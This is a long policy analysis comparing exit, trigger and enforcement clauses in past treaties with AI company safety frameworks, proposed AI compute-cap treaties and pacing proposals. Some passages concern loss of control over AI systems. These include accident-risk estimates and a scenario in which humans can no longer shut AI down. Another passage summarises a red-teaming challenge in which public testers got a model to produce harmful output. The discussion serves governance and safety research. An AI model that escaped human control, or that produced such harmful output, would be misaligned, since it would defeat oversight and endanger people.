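The table compares the 1936 naval treaty's clause on ship size with the other two procedures.

| | London naval treaty | Iran snapback | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An outsider's ship above the limits | A participant's notice of significant non-performance | A report by another party, the secretariat or the state itself |
| **Decision-maker** | Each party, after consultation | The complaining state, unless the Council votes to keep the relief | The meeting of the parties, on a committee's advice |
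| **Deadline** | Three months | 30 days, after a dispute stage of about 35 days or more | About three months for a reply, then the annual meeting |
| **Response** | Each party may exceed the limits as far as it thinks necessary | All the earlier UN sanctions return | Help, cautions or suspension of rights |
| **Result** | The limit rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938 | Sanctions returned in 2025, but Russia and China rejected them | Russia ended CFC production in 2000, almost five years late |

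An automatic response is useful against a violator with powerful allies, because those allies have to win a vote to stop it. It also makes the threat more believable. But much then depends on the trigger, and a false alarm can do as much damage as a real violation. The gun rule avoided the problem of false alarms because its trigger was a missed deadline. Snapback let the complaining state decide whether the violation was significant, so opponents of snapback attacked that state's right to complain.

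A discretionary response can fit the violation, but governments can spend months arguing about it. In 1938, Hull warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. The Montreal parties can be more patient because a few more years of Russian production harmed the ozone layer but didn't give Russia a decisive military advantage over the others.

The size of the response matters as much as who controls it. In 1938 the naval powers raised one limit and kept the rest of their treaty. The Europeans could not respond in a similarly limited way in the Security Council, although the Iran deal itself would have let them withdraw some of their own concessions. A small, reversible penalty would have been easier to use in 2021, when Iran's violations were less advanced. But a government may accept a small penalty and keep cheating, so the parties would also need larger ones available.

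None of these responses can force a government to comply if it would rather see the agreement collapse. Japan had already left the naval system, and the 1938 decision only freed the other powers to respond. Once the sanctions on Iran had returned, the Europeans had less left to threaten it with. Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which discourages a country from leaving only if it needs that trade.

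### What would carry over to an AI agreement?

Suppose state A suspects that state B is training a model above the compute cap in their treaty. The rule that Hull improvised in 1938 would be valuable here. If B refused an inspection it had agreed to accept, A could treat the suspicion as established, but only to justify a limited response. B might have innocent reasons to refuse, such as protecting military or commercial secrets. The treaty should therefore give B another way to answer the suspicion, perhaps through inspectors who report only whether the training run exceeds the cap.

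The reversed vote would also work in an AI treaty that had a council. A first response could begin unless the council voted to stop it, so B's allies could not block the response with a veto. The disputes over Iran suggest that the treaty should specify who may complain, whether a party in breach keeps that right, and how long a complaint remains valid. I would be wary of making the whole response automatic, though, since A may be wrong that B violated the treaty.

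A better arrangement would start with small automatic steps, such as immediate inspections and a ban on moving chips out of the suspected data centre, and leave the parties to decide on heavier measures once they have more evidence.

These deadlines would be too long for an AI agreement. Three months was tolerable for battleships because they took years to build. Suppose B's training run takes 90 days and A discovers it on day 30. A dispute stage of 35 days followed by a 30-day clock would end on day 95, after B had finished. The London procedure would end on day 120. The first response would have to begin within days of the complaint, and A could match B's run only if it had enough chips ready.

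Proportional release can also increase the danger that a limit was meant to reduce. If A and B adopted the cap because they feared losing control of a powerful AI system, letting A match B's run would add a second source of that danger. A larger British battleship, by contrast, offset a larger Japanese one without putting Britain in danger of losing control of its own ship. Release makes more sense for limits that mainly preserve a balance of power, such as caps on the number of chips each side may own.

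Visible equipment made violations easier to detect in the older cases, though less than one might expect. Shipyards and chemical plants are large and hard to move, yet the naval powers badly underestimated Japan's ships, and scientists took years to notice the new CFC emissions. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

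Economic leverage may be the hardest part to reproduce. Russia needed foreign money, and Iran wanted relief from sanctions. A large AI power might need neither, and it could retaliate against trade measures with its own. A could instead relax its controls on chip exports to B when the treaty begins and restore them automatically if B violates it. Restoring the controls would slow B's future growth, but B would keep the chips it had already bought, so some proposals would disable those chips.

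Help like that offered under the Montreal Protocol would suit honest failures better. A government might discover that one of its companies had exceeded the cap without permission, or that its officials had counted compute incorrectly. If reporting the mistake brought technical help and a deadline to correct it, the government would have less reason to hide it. The treaty would still need a rule for any model trained above the cap, because the company could keep using it while the parties discuss how to prevent the next mistake.

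## What ways out do AI companies' commitments contain?

A few AI companies have published policies on the safeguards they need before they train or release a dangerous model. Some of these policies have clauses that resemble escape clauses in trade agreements. But a company writes its policy alone, judges for itself whether the conditions for departing from it are met, and can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Much therefore depends on what the company must prove and disclose before it departs.

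### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

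OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI set four conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

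A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision, but nobody outside the company has a say.

Like a trade safeguard measure, the clause has a trigger, a duty to publicly disclose the departure and a limit on its size, but it has no time limit. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would not have to restore its own. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

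### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as stating that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

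Even the pledge in that version was less unconditional than many readers believed, because a footnote gave Anthropic a way out. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

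On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delay in two situations.

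Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

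Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in this situation, which is also the one that people who worry about an AI race usually have in mind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this is an intention, not a commitment.

The two companies' commitments also differ when evidence about rivals is unclear. OpenAI may not loosen its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. A treaty negotiator choosing between them should prefer OpenAI's approach, since companies and governments will rarely know much about each other's unreleased models.

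### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

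*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, then warned in its amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 9 November, in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it filed a second amendment stating that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

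METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thought that the company might have been late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of double the baseline rate, so honest people could disagree for months about whether the company had reached it.

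The November announcement probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that it was the leader and that OpenAI and its other rivals were not close behind, or strong evidence that every one of those rivals had careful safeguards. It would probably struggle to show either.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because its rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. This is stricter than the ordinary procedure, in which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

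But the board can also change the policy itself, after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A company with a policy like this can therefore drop a commitment the same day it announces the change, while a state has to wait three months to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Google's condition, and a comparison

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the vaguest condition of the three. In the February 2025 version, Google describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google doesn't define "similar" or promise to announce when it is not adopting a protocol for this reason.

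| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Disclosure | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | Public acknowledgement of the adjustment | Weaker safeguards, but stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a dangerous threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic's leadership and board | Acknowledgement of the overall risk and a case to the US government for regulation | Lower required safeguards |
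| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic loses its lead, or a rival with a comparable model can't make a strong safety argument | The chief executive and the responsible officer; the board and Trust as well if rivals' risks are a major reason | Analysis of competitors in the Risk Report | The duty to delay ends |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations don't adopt similar protocols | Internal councils | None specific to this condition | Google may not adopt the protocols |

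### Why make restraint depend on rivals?

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, those others set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one.

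In November, nine months after dropping the automatic pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its most important threshold, which fits this second argument. Anthropic might have found the declaration much harder to make if it then had to stop training. But it was also about to sell shares, and companies that mislead investors about important facts risk lawsuits, so the declaration may have had more to do with the prospectus than with the policy.

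A conditional promise can also discourage a rival from weakening its safeguards, since the others may then weaken theirs. This works only if the rival values the others' restraint more than a head start. The threat of retaliation keeps states A and B under their compute cap in much the same way.

### How three clauses can loosen one another

Suppose companies X, Y and Z all have strong safeguards. Y has a clause like OpenAI's, and Z has one like Anthropic's. Z is delaying a highly capable model until its safeguards are as good as those of X and Y. If X then releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, Y may adjust its requirements, as long as it stays more protective than X. Z no longer has two careful competitors, so its duty to delay ends. X's release therefore loosens the limits on all three companies, even though Y and Z have followed their policies.

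How much harm this does depends on the kind of risk. If the danger is misuse, criminals will choose the least protected model. X's model is already available to them, so slightly weaker safeguards at Y and Z add little risk, and Y can honestly say that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But once X repairs its safeguards, criminals will turn to Y and Z, and neither has promised to go back to its old standard.

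If the danger is a company losing control of its own system, each company adds to the total risk. Suppose each company's best system has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a serious accident with strong safeguards, 4 per cent with X's weak ones, and 3 per cent with safeguards slightly better than X's. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is as follows.

| Safeguards | Chance of at least one accident |
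|---|---|
| All three strong | 3.0% |
| X weak, Y and Z strong | 5.9% |
| X weak, Y and Z slightly better than X | 9.7% |

X's release adds 2.9 percentage points, and the permitted responses of Y and Z together add more, 3.8. Y's condition about overall risk should stop it from loosening here, if Y applies it honestly, but Z has no such condition.

A mistake could start the same process. Each of the three companies judges the other two once a year, which makes six judgments. If a company has a 10 per cent chance each time of wrongly finding that a rival has dropped its safeguards, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Y requires rigorous confirmation, which would lower that chance. But if Y loosens its safeguards because of a false alarm, X and Z then have a real reason to loosen theirs.

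A trigger can also tighten limits rather than loosen them. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer should stop certain work whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would also stop related work until they had suitable precautions. But a company that reported a dangerous result would also halt its competitors' related work, so every company would have an interest in the tests being easy to pass.

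### The proposals for joint pacing

In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies began to call for restraint that all the companies would share. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 of them ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and their letter sets no limit. It therefore needs no exit, trigger or penalty, though the tools they request would have to include all three.

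In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve AI capabilities more slowly. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access and let them publish their findings. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) points out that this step lets others see what the company is doing but doesn't slow it down.

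The replies were more supportive than specific. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. Nobody said what any company would do if another broke a promise to slow down.

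At the end of September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company will set up internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, assessments by an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

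The accord doesn't limit what the companies may build, and it has no exit clause or penalty. Its closest equivalent to a trigger is the duty to fix a problem once someone finds it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it also doesn't create a common auditor or testing method. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies were in effect told to press ahead and police themselves.

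In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. A law could supply the penalties that the voluntary plans lack. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic alone would judge whether that condition had been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to the premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If that premise is wrong, even a well-enforced speed limit would be too weak.

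### What competition law allows

Amodei's second step would have rivals agree on how fast to improve their products, which competition law often forbids. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's treaty rules specifically mention agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

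Good intentions may not protect an agreement between companies in court. In the 1970s an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models for dangerous capabilities would be much safer legally than one on when to release models or how large they may be.

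Conditional policies may appeal to companies partly because a company that announces on its own what it will do if its rivals behave in a certain way has not made an agreement with anyone. Such an announcement can still carry legal risk. In 2006 the American company Valassis settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had used a public call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war. A chief executive who announces that the company will delay its next model if two named competitors delay theirs could face a similar accusation.

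Government participation does not automatically protect companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The President's signature on the accord would therefore do little to protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates. Infobae reports that Amodei calls his second step legally challenging and wants an antitrust waiver from the US government.

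The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides a precedent for an antitrust waiver. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government organised and supervised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. For AI, officials could attend the meetings, confine the discussion to safety and set an expiry date. These conditions would also reduce the risk that the leading companies use a pacing agreement to shut out smaller ones. A statute that imposed the limits directly would be simpler, because companies could comply without making an agreement with each other.

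### Do conditional pledges bind anyone?

Defenders of conditional pledges can argue that an unconditional promise to stop was never credible, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and a company that expected to fall behind permanently would probably do so. A promise that depends on rivals at least describes what the company might do, and it gives the rivals a goal. If every competitor that had a highly capable model, or soon would, could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic's appendix would oblige the company to match their safeguards.

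Companies also sometimes make costly decisions to restrain themselves when no rule requires it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its unilateral commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei responded by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Such decisions are evidence of good faith, but they don't serve the purpose of a commitment, which is to let competitors know what Anthropic will do next time.

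The case against these pledges is stronger on most points. A company that wants to proceed decides whether its rivals are careful enough, mostly using information that only it has seen, and no one outside can require it to wait. The escape clauses that worked best in trade made governments give something up to use them, while a company that uses these mainly risks embarrassment. Anthropic also gave up its old commitment less than a year before it said it had met a threshold that might have triggered burdensome requirements under that commitment.

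Laws may eventually make company policies partly enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But according to Anthropic's policy, the company handles such legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Calvin complains, as thezvi reports, that Anthropic's separate framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The promises to delay may therefore be in a document that the state cannot enforce.

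Companies could make their pledges more credible without waiting for Congress to act or rivals to agree. They could let an outside evaluator decide whether a trigger has occurred, and they could promise ninety days' public notice before weakening their policies. A company that feared sudden recklessness by a rival could keep an emergency exception to the notice period, provided that the evaluator decided when it applied.

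## What ways out do proposed AI treaties contain?

A state that wants to get out of a treaty must use the exits in its text or break the treaty. For AI, such exits exist only in researchers' proposals so far, and these differ widely. One would make a departing state give up its AI chips before it left, while another would let it leave after four months and keep them. A third has very little written procedure and leaves the hardest decisions to bargaining between presidents.

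### Leaving without the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest terms. The team, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and the United States and China are its only initial members.

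The treaty has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft doesn't require the party to describe those events. During those 12 months, the withdrawing party must help the treaty's technical body and the Council members certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

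A departing state would lose any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The loss would therefore include nearly all the state's data-centre AI, including the chips that serve hospitals and banks. The other parties could still use force against it later if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

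Requiring state A to spend the notice year dismantling its data centres addresses a weakness of the arms control treaties, whose notice periods gave the departing state time to prepare. If A gave notice in January and had shut nothing down by June, state B would have good reason to expect A to leave with its data centres intact, so the clause has some value even if A ignores it. Interim deadlines would make it more useful, because under the current draft A could leave all the work to the last few weeks and claim to be complying until then.

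Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The lack of precedent is unsurprising, because a supreme-interests clause is meant to reassure a government that it can protect itself in an emergency, and under Article XV, state A would have to face the emergency without its AI chips. If the emergency were a large data centre in state C, which never signed, leaving would only weaken A relative to C. A government that wanted to build superintelligence itself would have no use for the clause either, because it would do better to cheat, or to leave without meeting the conditions and keep its chips.

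Scher and colleagues argue that leaving must be hard, because if one state left to race, others could follow. They concede that effective barriers are difficult to create, as with North Korea, which kept working on nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In considering whether states would sign, they assume that world leaders have already come to fear superintelligence. Members could offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join. They would also restrict chip exports to outsiders, so a state that refused to sign might never get the chips that Article XV would make it give up. However, at least one of the drafters has little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, because the team has no special expertise in this area.

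That explains reasonably well why a frightened government would sign, but less well why the same country would obey the clause ten years later. The government most likely to give notice is one whose new leaders no longer believe in the danger, and they would see no reason to destroy their data centres. Against a small state, export controls and sanctions might be enough. But if the departing state were the United States or China, the other would have to do most of the enforcing.

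The drafters mention stronger barriers that they chose to leave out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. These would make the clause less dependent on A's cooperation but harder to agree to.

The draft has a faster procedure for suspected violations than any of the older treaties discussed above. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. The Council can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and that article does not bar a member from voting on its own case. As long as the Council has two members, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each would then have to rely on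 its intelligence services, which the draft protects from interference.

### Who decides when the limits can loosen?

Most parties would presumably prefer the limits to end for everyone once the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for this, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world monitors. They leave the exact details open.

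The Council can amend the main text only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website gives every party a veto. Under its Article XIV, an amendment needs every party's acceptance, but one recommended by the Council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This protects the treaty from a hasty decision by the United States or China, but it also lets a country with no AI industry keep the limits from ending until someone pays it. Both versions provide for a review conference every three years.

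Finke compares the possible conditions using four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition captures whether the risk has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to meet it only on paper. *Verifiability* is how easily the parties can agree that the condition is met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves each state to change its mind. *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives Finke's ratings.

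| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
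| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with a high rating for accuracy, but is difficult to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen enough, though a government might weigh mass unemployment or rogue AI differently from the council. They could also require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition, the limits would have loosened while the system was still vulnerable.

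A condition that ends the limits after a period without incidents is easier to check but also easier to manipulate, because someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. A few years without incidents under the limits would also be little evidence of what would happen without them. If the limits end only when a global project exists, any state whose participation the treaty requires can prolong them by staying out.

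These ratings are one researcher's judgements. Finke calls the assessment qualitative, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, the precedent for having no relaxation condition is rated low in the text but medium in the table.

The ranking also depends on which criteria matter most. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but also expect it to bring large economic benefits. Finke doesn't add up the ratings, but a rough calculation that counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 shows how much the order matters. With equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and preparedness is one of three conditions with 8. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the fixed limit falls to 19. A government that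 cared mostly about avoiding disputes could therefore accept every rating in the table and still choose a different treaty.

Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have to accept these conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, any party could leave early with four months' notice.

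If the United States and China can't agree, the limits stay in place under the MIRI draft but eventually lapse under Finke's proposal. Under Finke's proposal, a party that wants to resume training can therefore reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a subset of the parties approve the conditions, but this would help only if the subset excluded the party that was holding out.

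The better default depends on how bad a premature end would be. If ending the treaty early could lead to human extinction, it makes sense to give the veto to the most cautious party, as MIRI does. But a government unsure about the danger would find it much easier to sign up for five years than for an unlimited term.

### Four months or twelve?

The two notice periods differ because they address different dangers. Finke is mainly worried about an outsider catching up. A member would need to be free of the limits before the outsider could start a large training run, so a long notice period would hurt that member. The MIRI drafters worry more about a member leaving in order to race. The other members would need time to see its data centres close, so a short notice period would hurt them.

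Finke bases the four months on construction times, reasoning that A should be able to withdraw as quickly as C could be ready to train. The fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four months, while the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12. Four months is fairly short by the standards of past treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 exit clauses that Koremenos and Nau examined. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, as does the Outer Space Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes much of its wording, requires only 90 days.

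Suppose C has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. A, which already has a data centre it could use, finds out after one month and gives notice at once. The table shows when A could lawfully start a run above the cap if the notice period were the only constraint.

| Notice period | A is free | If C needs 4 months to build | If C needs 12 months to build |
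|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | After month 5 | A starts 1 month after C | A can start 7 months before C |
| 12 months | After month 13 | A starts 9 months after C | A starts 1 month after C |

With four months' notice, A loses a month in the worst case and could probably make it up with a larger data centre. B would see A's notice and could give its own the same day. The members would then stay ahead of C, but the agreement would be over and all three states might be racing. Finke accepts this risk partly because the paper assumes that no party can switch off another's chips and that only damage to its reputation would deter a party from cheating. Under those conditions, a state that couldn't leave lawfully would probably break the treaty.

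The short notice period is worse for B if A is only using C as an excuse to leave. A decides for itself whether C's half-built data centre is an extraordinary event, and it keeps all its chips when it leaves. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States withdrew, four months' notice might not give China enough time to close that gap, let alone respond to anything new. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

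The row for 12 months hardly matters in the MIRI design, because A would have no chips to train with by the time it was free of the treaty. A could not respond to C by withdrawing, so the members would try to stop C, first with export controls and sanctions and ultimately by force. The design is based on the view that superintelligence would be a catastrophe no matter who built it, in which case A would gain nothing by finishing before C. Finke also treats the danger as one to all of humanity, but still wants the members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider. Which clause a government prefers will depend largely on whether it thinks winning the race would protect it.

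The caps also differ greatly in size. Finke's construction times assume a cap roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. C could reach the MIRI cap with much less computing power. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. At Scher and colleagues' price, those chips would cost around $31 million. They would also fit in an ordinary building, whereas the drafters expect satellites to pick out facilities with more than 10,000 chips. C might therefore not need four months of construction, and A might not notice within the first month.

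A training run of that size would not put C ahead of anyone immediately, because A and B could keep using the larger models they had trained before the treaty. The low cap gives the members some room for error. But it also makes the MIRI plan depend on tracking small shipments of chips, and a notice period based on the time needed to build a giant data centre would be of little use to its members.

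One treaty could cover both dangers by making the notice period depend on the reason for leaving. For example, A might be allowed to leave after four months if independent reviewers confirmed that C was close to the cap. Otherwise, A would have to wait 12 months under continued inspection. Letting A exceed the cap without leaving might be better still, and the 1936 naval treaty allowed this when an outsider built larger ships. Under both Finke's withdrawal clause and Article XV, A has to leave the whole agreement to deal with C.

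### A timetable without a rulebook

"AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, tells the story of a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the group puts the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

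In Hamamoto's summary of the timetable, the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop, although people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute, and most of the world has joined what is now called the Consortium. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chip factories would sell only to licensed customers and both countries would take part in the auditing.

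Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The members slow down whenever they need more time to be confident about safety, make almost all AI research public, and let companies in many countries catch up. They prefer progress from larger data centres to progress from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the members stop making it more capable. In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the requirements, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

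In Finke's terms, this last step is a relaxation condition based on preparedness. The regulators loosen the rules once alignment has become a mature science and the best systems have values that the public can inspect. The dates come from a story, however, so a party could not invoke them as deadlines. The final step is also irreversible, because people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down, and no fallback procedure would help after that.

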